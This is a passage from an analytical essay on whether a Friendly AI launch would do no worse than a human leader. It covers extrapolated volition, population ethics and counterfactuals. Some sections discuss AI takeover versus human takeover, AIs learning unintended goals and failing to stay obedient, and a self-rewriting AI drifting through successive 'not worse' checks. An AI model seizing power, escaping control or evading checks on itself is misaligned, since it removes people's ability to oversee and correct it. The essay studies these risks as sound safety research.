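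For somebody who controlled the Solar System, *l* would change as well. They would already own more than they could use, so taking a neighbour's share would bring them almost nothing, and even slight discomfort might stop them. But abundance doesn't reduce a desire for revenge, worship or superiority over others, so in those cases *l* would stay high while *c* fell. We can't learn from an experiment about money which kind of desire would dominate.

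### The case that people are a good baseline

Yudkowsky estimates that at least 99% of people share any given complex feature of human psychology. He also argues that if one could add everyone's preferences together, the selfish ones would largely cancel out, because each person's favour somebody different, while the altruistic ones would reinforce one another. This argument supports a large, representative group better than a single upload, because one person's selfishness would have nothing to cancel it.

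We also know far more about how people go wrong than about how a new kind of mind would. Psychologists can test for cruelty, historians can study what earlier rulers did, and lawyers have had centuries to design constitutions. But this evidence comes from people with ordinary brains who depended on others, so we can infer little from it about someone who thinks a thousand times faster than everyone else.

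The followers in the Swiss experiments had no say. Economists call this arrangement the dictator game and often compare it with the ultimatum game, in which the receiver can reject an offer and leave both sides with nothing. *In-Organization Ethics Power-Allocation Mechanisms and Members' Decision-Making Behavior* notes that the dictator game produces more unequal divisions. *The evolution of leader–follower reciprocity* proposes that voluntary leadership evolved as an exchange, in which followers give prestige in return for service. If so, leaders behave well partly because followers can withdraw their support, which an upload with absolute power would not need.

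A group can keep such checks as long as no member can overpower the rest. As a rough illustration, if each member of a council of five had an 80% chance of abusing power, about the share of high-power leaders who broke their own standard, and abuse required all five to agree, the chance of abuse would fall to 33% if they decided independently. Real members would not decide independently, because they could offer one another a share of the proceeds. Requiring unanimity would also let one stubborn member block a good decision.

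Yudkowsky agrees that groups are often more trustworthy than individuals, but he attributes this to specifically human faults. An outsider is less likely to be taken in by someone else's rationalisations, and members of a group seldom share the same selfish goals. He compares people to Lego bricks, which need elaborate assembly to approximate the right shape, and AI to clay, which an engineer can mould directly. On this view, an AI without those faults would gain nothing from joining a committee. That may be true of a finished Friendly AI, but outside checks also catch honest mistakes and badly chosen goals. Programmers who expect to make errors, as Yudkowsky says they should, have good reason to want such checks.

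### Hibbard's political objection

Bill Hibbard thought it was a mistake to rely on anyone's good character for safety. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (Hibbard, 2003), he argued that the organisations with the largest computers would decide what the most powerful AIs valued. Researchers might have the important ideas, but companies and governments would hire them, buy their work or seize it. Companies would then make their AIs pursue profit, and governments would make theirs pursue political and military power. Hibbard thought only a strong public movement, acting through elected governments and an agency that monitored AI development, could force these organisations to serve everybody's interests.

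Yudkowsky replied that few people want to destroy the world and that the real danger is doing it by accident. He thought that people who saw the main question as who gets to command an AI would not understand enough to build one that obeyed. He argued that anyone who could give an AI whatever values they liked could also give it values that represented the whole species, so capable builders would have "nothing to fight over". He also doubted that officials could tell from a design whether it was safe.

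Hibbard returned to the subject in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory* (2005). By then Yudkowsky was proposing to base an AI's goals on humanity's extrapolated volition, meaning what people would want if they knew more and thought longer. Hibbard considered this clearer than the earlier theory but said it still ignored politics. He recalled George Davida, a professor in Milwaukee who tried to patent an encryption device in 1977. By Hibbard's account, the US government threatened Davida with prison if he publicised it. Hibbard expected the government to treat a small group close to building true AI the same way. He also noted that if the group's system decided against creating a superintelligence, somebody else could still create one.

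Hibbard was right about who would own advanced AI, since the most capable AIs of 2026 belong to companies with enormous computing budgets. Yudkowsky's belief that anyone able to build a Friendly AI would be above using it for narrow ends is a guess about character, and the Swiss results give little support to such guesses. His doubts about inspection have held up better, because nobody can yet reliably determine a large network's goals.

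If Hibbard is right, a fair comparison needs realistic institutions on both sides. The AI would be one that a company built under commercial pressure, which may be worse than the one its programmers planned. The human start might be a coalition of states that stopped every project for several years. In the earlier arithmetic, this joint delay helped everyone, but no single team could arrange it.

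### Whether uploads should go first

Carl Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) considers how a society of uploads might develop. An upload is software, so a successful one could make thousands of copies of itself. Shulman argues that competition would favour groups of related copies whose members were willing to sacrifice themselves for the group. Such groups could coordinate much better than ordinary people, which might help them solve global problems but would also make it easier for them to override everyone else's values. The checks that make human groups safer would be weak inside such a group, because its members would rarely disagree.

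In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gives three possible advantages of developing uploads first: we understand human minds better than artificial ones, uploads would inherit human motives, and the takeoff might be slower. But somebody would probably still build a superintelligent AI afterward, so humanity would have to survive two dangerous transitions instead of one. Bostrom also warns that research on copying brains could first produce "neuromorphic" AI, which borrows some of the brain's methods without reproducing any particular person. He considers this more dangerous than an AI designed from scratch.

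The extra transition makes uploads much less attractive. The earlier arithmetic of waiting for an upload treated the upload as the end of the story. If an AI follows the upload, both have to go well. Let *e* be the risk from the uploads, *a₁* the AI's risk if it comes first, and *a₂* its risk if it comes after them. Uploads first is the better order when

(1 − *e*)(1 − *a₂*) > 1 − *a₁*.

With the earlier figures of 7% for *e* and 10% for *a₁*, *a₂* has to be below about 3.2%, so the uploads would have to remove two thirds of the AI's risk to break even. They might manage it, since fast uploads could do centuries of safety research in a few years, but they would have to avoid racing one another in the meantime.

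Brain emulation is also far behind AI. In 2024 researchers published a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's whole brain, with about 140,000 neurons, and in 2025 another team published one for a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex. A human brain has around 86 billion neurons, about 600,000 times as many as the fly. A wiring diagram also leaves out much of how the connections behave and how they change with learning, so it is not an emulation. Biologists mapped the 302 neurons of the roundworm *C. elegans* in 1986, but decades of work have not produced a generally accepted emulation of the worm. AI might speed this work up enormously, but a very capable AI would then have arrived first. For any launch in the next few years, the realistic human alternatives to a seed AI are ordinary people and their institutions.

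### Human takeover and AI takeover

An ordinary person with a powerful AI could still seize control of the world. In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, which he presents as a rough note, Davidson (2025) compares this with an AI seizing control for itself and leans towards thinking that a human takeover would be worse.

He starts from the view that AIs will probably live up to human moral standards better than a random person does. Evolution often rewarded people for selfishness and cruelty, and ordinary life still does. Developers reward AIs for being helpful and honest, and can watch what the AIs do and even what they think. He found the models of the time kinder and more patient than most people.

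But minds that seize power are not typical, a point Davidson devotes much of the essay to. We know roughly how human values vary, whereas an AI's could turn out to be almost anything. For example, suppose moral quality follows a bell curve in both groups, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for people, and a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 3 for AIs. If only those below −1 take over, the AIs that do so average about −2.8 and the humans about −1.5, even though AIs in general score higher.

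Davidson thinks this picture is too harsh on AI. Whether a mind seizes power depends heavily on its respect for law and for other people's control, and only partly on how good its long-term goals are. Developers might fail to make an AI obedient but still succeed in making it care about people. If goals had no influence on the decision to seize power, the AIs above would keep their average of 1. Selection could be severe among humans, because those willing to take over the world are more likely to be narcissistic, manipulative or callous. They might also want revenge or enjoy cruelty, which he thinks is less likely in an AI. He adds that an AI able to take over would be too clever to make certain disastrous mistakes, such as mishandling threats, though a person could avoid them by taking an AI's advice.

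He has doubts about his own premise too. Future developers may train AIs mostly on tasks that a computer can score automatically, such as programming. Such training would reward them for finishing work efficiently, and an AI with little else in its character might use the future for something of almost no value to people.

Several people made this point in the LessWrong discussion of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*. One argued that networks trained by trial and error routinely learn goals quite different from those intended, and that an AI with such a goal is much more likely than a human ruler to cause extinction. Hardly anyone wants humanity to die out, and most of what people want, from love to fearful obedience, involves other people. A surviving population could also someday regain its freedom.

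Another participant answered that no human has ever had enough power for us to know what one would do with it. Conquerors needed soldiers, workers and allies, so even the cruellest had practical reasons to keep people alive. A ruler with advanced AI wouldn't need them, and might find artificial companions more agreeable than real ones. This is a good reason to distrust the historical record as a guide, but it doesn't show that many rulers would replace everybody. The risk of extinction still seems higher with an AI whose goals nobody chose.

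The evidence that AIs are nice has a similar weakness. One commenter guessed that Claude, Anthropic's model, was more altruistic than the median Western person in simulated scenarios, but noted that the model had nothing to gain or lose. Before they had any power, 97% of the Swiss students also gave answers that rejected the selfish option.

Davidson's question is narrower than the criterion. He compares an AI that has escaped human control with a person who has seized control. A Friendly AI would take the lead because its makers chose to launch it, and a human start could involve someone who never sought power. His argument bears mainly on how bad each kind of failure would be. In the earlier example of the despot, the upload did slightly better than an AI that failed less often, because a failed AI left nothing of value. If a failed AI left a world worth more than 12.5, on a scale where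 success is worth 100, the AI would do better than the upload.

It might do so if the AI itself, or whatever it created, had moral value. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* suggests that people often dismiss this possibility because they picture a "paperclip maximizer", an AI that cares only about making paperclips. The AI researcher Paul Christiano explored the possibility in a 2018 essay, which is the subject of *Philosophical Cyborg (Part 2)...or, The Good Successor*. His best guess was that the highest-impact question in moral philosophy is which AIs would make good successors.

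Christiano's main example is a deliberately implausible way to build an AI. Someone simulates the Earth and restarts the simulation until evolution produces a civilisation. When its members are slightly less advanced than we are, the simulators show them the real world and hand over control. These beings are unaligned, because nobody designed them to do what humans want, but handing over to them might still be much better than extinction. Their lives and achievements could be valuable in themselves. A version of the golden rule could also apply, since we might hope that other civilisations in our position would do the same for beings like us. The simulators could try to select a civilisation that would be equally generous, but they would have to predict how an alien society would behave with powers it had never held.

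One objection is that we would welcome these successors only because we expect their values to resemble ours, in which case they are already roughly aligned. That is probably true of any successor we would choose with confidence. But resemblance to humans is not a sufficient test, because humans include sociopaths and sadists, as Dale and Saad point out in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*. An AI could satisfy the criterion and still be a poor choice if a gentle simulated civilisation would do better than the people in the comparison class.

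## By whose values an outcome counts as no worse

The examples so far gave each outcome a single number, such as 60 for a person's plan and 70 for the AI's, without saying whose values it was based on. That is harmless only if everyone agrees on the numbers. A devout believer, a libertarian and somebody who mainly wants to own a galaxy could watch the same superintelligence and disagree about whether they would have done better themselves. So a claim that an outcome is "at least as good" has to specify a standard. The obvious candidates are each person's own values, the combined values of humanity, what people would want after much more thought, and a moral standard that holds regardless of what anyone wants.

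### Each person's own values

Ana is the natural judge of whether she would have done better than the AI. On this view, the AI meets the criterion if every person thinks its outcome would be at least as good as the outcome of taking the lead themselves. Formally, *Vᵢ(AI)* ≥ *Vᵢ(i)* for every person *i*, where *Vᵢ(h)* is how good *i* thinks the outcome would be with *h* in the lead.

Suppose that Ana, Ben and Chloe are the only people, and that each cares only about their own share of all resources. Whoever went first would keep 0.8 and give the other two 0.1 each. To pass, the AI has to give each of them 0.8, or 2.4 in total. No AI can do this, however intelligent or well-meaning, because there is only 1 to divide. In general, *n* people who would each keep a share *k* can all get that share only if *nk* is at most 1.

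Generous people don't cause this problem. If all three would have shared equally, an equal division by the AI matches the outcome of each person's start. The AI therefore becomes less likely to pass as people become greedier in how they would use the lead.

Yudkowsky's clause compares the AI with the start of "any living human", which includes Ana's own start, and that gives her 0.8. Nobody can count on going first, so one could instead compare the AI with a lottery among human starts, though this is not the comparison the clause makes. If the three drew lots for the lead, each would have a one in three chance of 0.8 and a two in three chance of 0.1, which averages to a third. An equal division gives each of them a third for certain, so a cautious person would prefer the AI to the lottery.

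Yudkowsky's third requirement from 2001, normative political feasibility, offers a better answer. He wanted whatever a person could still gain or lose from open questions to be tiny compared with the gain everybody shares. This is possible if the value of resources levels off as a person's share grows. Suppose a share *x* is worth *x*/(*x* + 0.001) to its owner, so that someone with a thousandth of everything is half satisfied. The table compares this person with two who are harder to satisfy. Each begins with a millionth of all resources, and the last column shows how much of the possible gain they lose by sharing equally instead of going first.

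| How a person values a share *x* | An equal third | Going first (0.8) | Part of the gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels off: *x*/(*x* + 0.001) | 0.997 | 0.999 | 0.17% |
| Grows ever more slowly: ln(*x*/0.000001) | 12.7 | 13.6 | 6.4% |
| In proportion: *x* | 0.333 | 0.8 | 58% |

With a margin of 0.002, people of the first kind would all accept the AI. They gain about 0.996 from an equal division, and the amount left to fight over is less than a five-hundredth of that. For people of the last kind, the amount left to fight over is larger than the shared gain, so no small margin is enough.

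Three people are an easy case. With eight billion, an equal share would be worth only about 0.0000001 on the same formula, so people would have to be content with much less than a thousandth of everything. A share that small would probably satisfy ordinary wants. An eight-billionth of the mass of the planets is roughly the mass of an asteroid 60 kilometres across, which should be enough for a long life and a very large house.

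Few people today want more than that. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay on whether humanity could reach a nearly ideal future, gives two reasons why more of them might. As people become enormously rich, they satisfy the wants for which more resources eventually add little, and turn to wants without that limit. Advice from superintelligent AI could also lead more people to views on which twice the resources are twice as good. These people need not be selfish. A total utilitarian, who wants as much happiness as possible to exist, would always want another galaxy because its resources could support more happiness.

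Trade can satisfy some of them. If only Chloe wants resources without limit, the AI can give her 0.8 and the others 0.1 each. Ana and Ben then each get 0.990, less than 0.01 below what they would have had by going first, and Chloe loses nothing. If Ben also wants resources without limit, he and Chloe together need 1.6 and the bargain fails. Forethought describes a larger version of this deal, in which people of conventional tastes take the Milky Way and total utilitarians take every other galaxy within reach. Some rivals could even share the same resources. For example, people who care only about bliss and people who care mainly about wisdom could agree to build a society that is both blissful and wise.

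Such bargains work badly between people who want similar things. In one of Forethought's examples, Annie and Bob both care about worship but disagree over which deity, while Claudia cares about the environment. Annie can probably strike a better deal with Claudia than with Bob, although Bob's values look closer to hers. The size of each person's share also doesn't matter if Bob's religion requires Annie to convert.

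People who can bargain can also threaten. Someone indifferent to animals could threaten to mistreat many of them unless an animal lover handed over resources. Forethought warns that even a few carried-out threats could destroy much of the future's value if bad things count for more than good ones. An AI that enforced bargains and prevented threats would have an advantage over a world of rival human leaders, but it's unclear whether everyone would agree to such a rule.

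### Humanity's combined values

If outcomes are judged on a single scale for all of humanity, the AI does not have to satisfy each person separately. In 2001 Yudkowsky proposed to build such a scale by "superposing" people's preferences. He divided a person into three layers: a panhuman layer of mental machinery that almost everyone shares, a Gaussian layer of abilities and strengths of feeling that vary along a bell curve, and a personality layer of individual beliefs and memories. He wanted the AI's morality to rest on the first two, so that it would not depend on what the programmers happened to believe.

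He pictured each preference as a cloud spread over possible events, densest around the events that best satisfy it. The AI would overlay everyone's clouds and look for their shared centre. He expected selfish preferences to cancel out in the overlay and altruistic ones to build up.

In the three-person example, Ana, Ben and Chloe each value their own share of the resources in proportion to its size. When the AI adds up these values, the total is 1 however it divides the resources, so their selfish wishes cancel out. If all three also have even a slight preference for fairness, that preference determines the division.

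Yudkowsky defended the result with two children arguing over a candy bar. One says he should get all of it, and the other says they should each get half. Splitting the difference would give the first child three quarters, which rewards him for the greedier claim, and Yudkowsky thought the only fair answer was half each. He wrote that if 95% of humanity agrees, it makes no difference that each of the remaining 5% thinks it fairer to own the entire Solar System.

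The criterion now requires the AI's outcome to score at least as high on the combined scale as any human start. Ana's plan, under which she keeps 0.8, scores lower than an equal division, so the AI passes, and Ana's objection counts as one view among three.

The weak point is adding up people's wishes, because nobody knows how to measure one person's strength of feeling against another's. The selfish wishes cancelled only because the three people counted equally. If Chloe feels everything twice as strongly as the others, the total is *x*(Ana) + *x*(Ben) + 2*x*(Chloe), which is highest when Chloe gets everything.

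Voting avoids the measurement but can produce a cycle. If people vote for their own interests, giving Ana and Ben half each beats an equal division by two votes to one. Ana's original plan beats the half-and-half split, because she gains and Chloe gets 0.1 instead of nothing. But an equal division beats Ana's plan, since Ben and Chloe both prefer it. Majority voting therefore can't rank the AI's equal division consistently against the alternatives.

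Yudkowsky's version avoids the circularity if people vote on what is fair, as he intended, and nearly all of them agree. Nearly all the Swiss students condemned selfish leadership before play began, which suggests that majorities this large exist. But a combined scale would be very different if it were based on what the students did as leaders rather than what they said.

### Extrapolated volition

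In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) chose the values people would have if they were who they wished to be. He replaced the 2001 proposal with an AI that works out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were closer to their own ideals and had grown up further together. The AI acts where those wishes agree. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, he still used the word "superpose", but applied it to the values people might settle on after reflection.

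In his examples, a man called Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is for box A, while his volition (what he wants in the relevant sense) is for box B. Later Fred decides to kill Steve and says he's doing it to protect other people. The AI examines Fred's mind and finds that he is rationalising his hatred of Steve, that he believes hatred never justifies killing, and that a less hateful Fred would be horrified. It concludes that Fred's volition does not include the murder.

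Yudkowsky described three ways in which an extrapolation can become unreliable:

- *Spread* is unpredictability, as when Fred might equally well want a banana tomorrow or not want one.
- *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when he would complain whether or not he got the banana.
- *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the present Fred.

The AI would consider how strong and clear people's wishes were as well as how many people held them, so a weak and muddled wish held by 60% of people might lose to a strong and clear one held by 10%. The AI would also need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose there were an 80% chance that our distant future selves would treasure cheesecake for reasons we can't understand. Yudkowsky thought this was a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake but a good reason to stop anyone from destroying it. Two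 days after writing these rules, he decided they might make the programmers' first attempt too hard to replace. He wanted the extrapolation to be only a starting point, from which humanity could choose an entirely different system.

If extrapolated volition is the measure of outcomes, an AI built to carry it out is almost certain to do no worse than a human start, provided that it works. The AI chooses outcomes by that same measure, so a person who went first could at best reach an outcome the AI would also have chosen. Any competent AI does well on the measure it was built to maximise, so this result is reassuring only if extrapolated volition is a good measure.

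Yudkowsky admitted that perhaps only 20% of people are nice, even after extrapolation, and that the other 80% could vote to let everyone do as they like with their own computers, including creating conscious beings and torturing them. He called this "a real possibility" and refused to rule it out in advance, because programmers who adjusted the result to suit themselves would be taking over the world. The programmers could still decline to launch, or appoint a "Last Judge" to approve or veto the predicted outcome. If humanity failed, he would allow them perhaps three attempts with different starting populations or methods, which gives them about 1.6 bits of influence over the future (log₂ 3). These limits protect humanity from the programmers, but they leave the nice minority dependent on one person's veto. By that minority's values, one of its own members would have been a better starting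 point for the AI.

Christian Rovner asked why basic rights should be subject to a vote. Yudkowsky answered that the AI has to learn about rights from somebody, and that if most of extrapolated humanity did not recognise a right, enforcing it would mean giving a minority power over everyone else. He expected that if he wrote down ten rights himself, he would get at least three wrong. He also opposed giving each person a separate extrapolation, because separate processes could never vote to join up again, while a collective process can later vote to set individuals free. Infants are a particular difficulty, because a six-month-old's wishes may not include growing into a human adult.

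Yudkowsky tested the fairness of the plan by imagining that al-Qaeda's programmers were building a superintelligence and sincerely wanted to avoid a terrible mistake. He could not persuade them to adopt his values. The best advice they might accept was to distrust their present selves and include everyone in the extrapolation, so he thought he should follow that advice too. In the discussion of *What I Think, If Not Why*, the economist Robin Hanson objected that even a preference for a fair procedure is somebody's preference, and that many people would regard building an AI to impose it as an act of war. Yudkowsky replied that a person who cuts a pie into three equal shares is not on the same moral level as one who seizes it all, even though both act on their own values. This answers a charge of selfishness, but it is a weaker answer to people who want no superintelligence at all, because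 that wish can't be divided into shares.

The plan also needs people's extrapolated wishes to agree. Yudkowsky expected better knowledge and clearer thinking to help, since many disputes rest on factual mistakes. He also expected people's hatreds to cancel out, as their selfish wishes do, while love for everyone, like Gandhi's and Martin Luther King's, would add up.

Forethought is much more doubtful. People now agree on the value of health and wealth partly because these are useful for almost any purpose. With enough technology, a life designed for maximum pleasure would no longer resemble one designed to satisfy as many preferences as possible, and people who had seemed to agree on wanting "wellbeing" would find that they wanted different things. Forethought compares moral reflection to two people walking in directions that differ by one degree. They are 17 centimetres apart after ten metres,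 but nearly three kilometres apart after a hundred miles.

Forethought adds that reflection involves choices, such as how much to trust first intuitions and how far to move from one's present self. If there is no correct way to make these choices, different extrapolations can give different rankings, and the same AI could pass under one ranking and fail under another. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to shut down safely if it found that humanity wanted nothing coherent. People would then go on without it, and apart from the time and effort lost, the AI would have done no worse than a human start.

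Even a successful extrapolation might appal the people whose values were extrapolated. Yudkowsky points out that an American from 1800 would have been shocked by much of the year 2000, including some of its best features, and he was certain that a good future would contain something that horrifies us. An AI could therefore do better than any human start by our extrapolated values but worse by our current ones. Yudkowsky left open whether the theory would need a Last Judge with the power to veto the outcome. Such a judge would block moral progress if it vetoed everything shocking and would be useless if it tolerated everything.

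### An objective standard

The last candidate standard is moral truth that doesn't depend on what anyone wants. In 2001 Yudkowsky hoped for moral claims that someone could prove as facts without first assuming another moral claim, and so explain even "to a rock". He was willing to use such a morality if it turned up, but he did not rely on finding one.

Under this standard, the AI has to produce an outcome that really is at least as good, even if everybody hates it. Pleasing everyone would not be enough, because we might all be as wrong about some practice as earlier societies were about slavery. The conflict between Ana, Ben and Chloe disappears, because only one ranking counts, but nobody can check whether the AI has met the standard without first settling moral philosophy.

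Yudkowsky thought extrapolated volition would cover this case, because if some chain of moral reasoning would convince any human who heard it with an open mind, the extrapolated people would hear it and be convinced. But if no extrapolated human would ever find the right morality persuasive, the AI will miss it, though an upload probably would too.

The human baseline may be very low on an objective scale. If only a narrow range of futures is nearly as good as possible, most leaders will miss it even with the best intentions. William MacAskill, who co-wrote Forethought's essay, once put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1% of what it could be, and now puts it at 5–10%. On his figures, an AI could match the average human start and still waste at least nine tenths of the available value.

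### When neither outcome is better

Each of these judges may be unable to rank some pairs of outcomes. Let A be a settled world of long, secure lives, and B a riskier one with more exploration and discovery. A thoughtful judge might have no preference between them. If the two were equally good, any improvement to one would make it the better choice. But suppose A+ is the same as A except that everybody lives one year longer. The judge prefers A+ to A and still has no preference between A+ and B, so A and B cannot have been equally good. Hare (2010), in *Take the sugar*, calls this attitude "insensitive to mild sweetening".

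Philosophers disagree about how to explain these cases. One world might be better without our knowing it, or the two might be incomparable. The philosopher Ruth Chang argues that they can be "on a par", a fourth relation alongside better, worse and equal. She imagines a terrible sculptor, plainly less creative than Mozart, who improves in tiny steps until he is as good as Michelangelo. It would be strange if one tiny step made him impossible to compare with Mozart. Chang concludes that Michelangelo and Mozart are comparable, although neither is more creative and they are not equally so. *Hard Choices Made Harder* distinguishes parity, a relation between the things themselves, from ambivalence, a state of mind.

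For the criterion, it matters whether the AI has to be "at least as good" as a human start or merely "not worse".

| The AI's outcome, compared with the human start | At least as good? | Not worse? |
|---|---|---|
| Better | Yes | Yes |
| Equal | Yes | Yes |
| On a par | No | Yes |
| Incomparable | No | Yes |
| Worse | No | No |

Yudkowsky wrote "at least as good", which is a harder test than "not worse". The easier test can be far too easy. Suppose each person judges by their own values, and one outcome is better than another only if somebody prefers it and nobody objects. Then any two different ways of dividing all the resources among Ana, Ben and Chloe are incomparable, since whatever one person gains another loses. An AI that gave everything to Ben would be "not worse" than an equal division, or than any of the three human starts. Every division that wastes nothing passes this test, but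 no division can pass the harder one against all three starts.

"Not worse" also doesn't carry over from one comparison to the next. B is not worse than A+, and A is not worse than B, but A is worse than A+. If an AI rewrites itself and checks only that each version's outcome is not worse than the last one's, it can go from A+ to B and then to A, and everybody loses a year of life. It could then go to a slightly worse B, and so on through thousands of versions, with every change passing the check. Comparing each new version's outcome with the original's would catch the loss.

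Another problem arises when the programmers don't know how things will turn out. In Hare's puzzle, a coin toss decides which of two prizes, neither preferred to the other, goes into which of two closed boxes, and one of the boxes also gets a small extra. The choice between an AI and a human start can have the same structure. Let B+ be B with an extra year of life for everyone, and suppose the two states are equally likely.

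| | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Human start | A+ | B+ |
| AI | B | A |

The judge has no preference between the outcomes in either state, so the AI is never worse. But the human start offers the same even chance of a settled world or an adventurous one, with an extra year of life either way, so the AI is the worse choice when judged by its prospects. An AI that passes the state-by-state reading also passes on expected value if the standard is "at least as good", but not necessarily if the standard is "not worse".

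Hare advises taking the box with the extra. *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* defends a rule that supports him, under which one must prefer a gamble that offers the same chances of outcomes one prefers. The rival rule allows any gamble that is certain not to end in an outcome one likes less. It has some appeal here because programmers who learned the true state would not object to the AI, whichever state it was, but the paper rejects this argument. *Hard Choices Made Harder* uses puzzles of this kind to show that no decision theory can satisfy a handful of constraints that each look reasonable. For a launch decision, the case for Hare's advice seems stronger, because the programmers have to choose before they learn the state, and the extra year is the only difference they can foresee.

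### Different people in each future

The AI's future and the human one would also soon contain different people. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit pointed out that who is born depends on exactly when conception happens, so any large change in how people live changes who exists later. After a few generations, the two futures might have no inhabitants in common.

Suppose ten billion people eventually live in the AI's future, each with a wellbeing of 30, where anything above 0 is worth living. In the human future, ten billion different people would each have had 80. The AI's future looks worse, but nobody in it is worse off, because none of them would otherwise have existed. If an outcome is worse only when it is worse for somebody, the AI does no worse than the human start as long as it treats the people alive at launch well. Parfit called this the non-identity problem.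 For populations of equal size, he proposed comparing how well off people are, whoever they turn out to be, and by that principle the AI does worse.

Futures with different numbers of people are harder to compare. If the AI's future contains forty billion people with a welfare of 30 each, and the human one contains ten billion at 80, the AI's future has the higher total, 1,200 billion against 800 billion, but the lower average. Ranking futures by total welfare leads to what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion, that a large enough population with lives barely worth living would be better than ten billion excellent lives. Ranking them by average welfare can count adding people who are glad to be alive as a loss. Parfit looked for a theory that avoided both kinds of result and did not find one. Someone could instead treat futures with different numbers of people as incomparable, but the AI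 would then count as "not worse" in many cases where people strongly disagree about whether it had done well.

Asking the inhabitants would not settle it either, because people in both futures might sincerely prefer their own. An AI could also influence the answer by deciding who exists. Forethought expects it to become possible to design digital minds that never complain and really enjoy serving others. Inhabitants like these would rate their future highly even if no one alive today would want it. Extrapolated volition avoids this by starting from the people alive when the AI is launched, so everyone born later counts only as much as those people would want them to.

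## Whether there is a fact about what humans would have brought about

Even if everyone agreed on a scale of value, the claim that the AI did no worse than a human start would be partly counterfactual, because it depends on what would have happened otherwise. After launching the AI, the programmers could in principle score its outcome, but the human start it replaced would never happen, so they would have no second outcome to score. The earlier tables listed a value for each person in each state as though anyone could look these values up.

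### The standard account and the untossed coin

Philosophers mostly follow an account of counterfactuals that Robert Stalnaker (1968) and David Lewis (1973) developed. In Alan Hájek's summary in *Similarity accounts of counterfactuals*, "if A were the case, C would be the case" is true when C holds in the possible worlds most similar to ours in which A holds. A possible world is a complete way things might have gone. To decide whether a screen would have gone dark if somebody had pulled the plug, we consider the worlds most like ours in which somebody pulls it. The screen goes dark in all of them, so the claim is true.

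The account runs into trouble when the most similar worlds have different outcomes. Hájek, in *Most Counterfactuals are False*, considers a coin that nobody ever tosses. It lands heads in some of the closest worlds where someone tosses it and tails in others. On Lewis's version, the claim that it would have come up heads is false, and so is the matching claim about tails. Stalnaker holds that one world is closest but that it is indeterminate which, so neither claim is true or false. He imagines Tweedledee and Tweedledum arguing about a coin that a thief has stolen. One of them is right if the thief took it after the toss but before they could look, but if he took it before the toss, there is no fact for either of them to be right about.

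Hájek argues that a high probability of an outcome doesn't make it true that the outcome would happen. Suppose a coin has a 0.999999 chance of heads, and someone insists that it would therefore land heads if tossed. They would have to say the same about each toss in a series of 100 million, and so conclude that tails would never come up. But the expected number of tails is 100, and the chance of none is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. He concludes that even "if I jumped, I would come down" is false, because quantum mechanics allows a minute chance that he wouldn't. Few people will go that far, but the criterion still has a problem if they don't, because the chance that a person with absolute power would turn out badly is far higher than one in a million.

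### Starts that nobody can specify

Hájek (2024), in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, uses this argument against moral theories that compare an act's results with the results of its alternatives. An act that nobody performs has no results, so we can ask only what would have followed from it, and that depends on a vast number of chance events, including who would have been born.

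Hájek argues that even if physics is deterministic, so that each beginning has exactly one future, we never describe the beginning precisely enough to determine that future. He quotes an example from Hare's *Obligation and Regret When There is No Fact of the Matter* (2011), in which a wheel of fortune has alternating red and black sectors and the exact force of the spin determines the colour. "If you had spun the wheel" does not specify the force, so there is no fact about which colour you would have got.

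"If the programmers had given the lead to a person instead" leaves far more open, such as the hour, the hardware and what they told the person first. Adding these details would not fix the comparison, because nobody can control events finely enough to choose one exact version over others that differ slightly, a problem Hájek calls clumsiness. Any start that people can choose is therefore too loosely specified to have a single future. Even a perfect description of one person's movements would leave out the rest of the world, which also affects what happens next.

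This undermines the state-by-state reading of the criterion, which compares *V(AI, s)* with *V(h, s)* in whichever state *s* is real. If *s* includes the results of chance events that only the human start would have set off, there may be no fact about which state is real. If *s* leaves them out, *V(h, s)* is a spread of values instead of a single number.

Some facts about what would have happened do seem fixed. If you turn down a bet on heads and the coin then lands heads, most people would say you would have won, because your bet could not have affected the toss. By the same reasoning, a comet already heading for Earth would have arrived whoever took the lead. Hájek replies that very little nearby is independent of what we do, since any act disturbs its surroundings and the disturbance spreads at the speed of light. A rival AI project is certainly not independent, because its staff would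 hear who had taken the lead and react.

### Hidden facts and regret

Stefánsson (2017), in *Counterfactual Skepticism and Multidimensional Semantics*, proposes that there are basic facts about what would have happened, which don't depend on anything that did happen. There would then be a truth about how the untossed coin would have landed. Hájek finds such facts mysterious. We can check a prediction about a coin toss when the coin lands, but we can't check a claim about a toss that never happened.

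*No fact of the middle* (Khoo 2022) uses regret to argue against hidden facts about what would have happened. If such facts existed, we wouldn't know them, so we would be unsure whether regret was fitting even in cases where we plainly do know. Suppose that an AI produces an outcome worth 5, and that the human start could have led to 40 or to 90. People would be right to regret the launch without knowing which of the two they had missed. The case is harder if the AI's outcome is worth 65. If there is a hidden fact, regret is then either fitting or misplaced, and nobody will ever find out which.

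The two views have much the same consequence for programmers, because either there is no fact for the state-by-state guarantee to refer to or nobody could check that fact, even afterward. An AI that did better than everything the human start might have led to would meet the guarantee on both views, but that is an extremely demanding standard. Hare suggests a more useful way to think about the choice. He argues that what an omniscient well-wisher would want you to do can differ from what you have most reason to do. Programmers could have excellent reasons to prefer one start to another even if there is no fact about the result for an omniscient being to know.

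A superintelligent leader might also make much of this luck unimportant. In ordinary history, which children are born matters partly because one of them may become a tyrant. If the leader ran something like Yudkowsky's Sysop, a would-be tyrant could do little damage, so many different histories would be about equally good. The main thing left to chance would be the leader's own values, because nobody else could correct them.

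### The upload who improves himself

Suppose the human start is an upload called Daniel, whose concern for animals has a weight of 0.1 on a scale where his strongest concern is 1. He plans two changes to his mind. One triples his concern for the suffering of others, and the other makes his values more coherent by dropping any whose weight is below 0.2.

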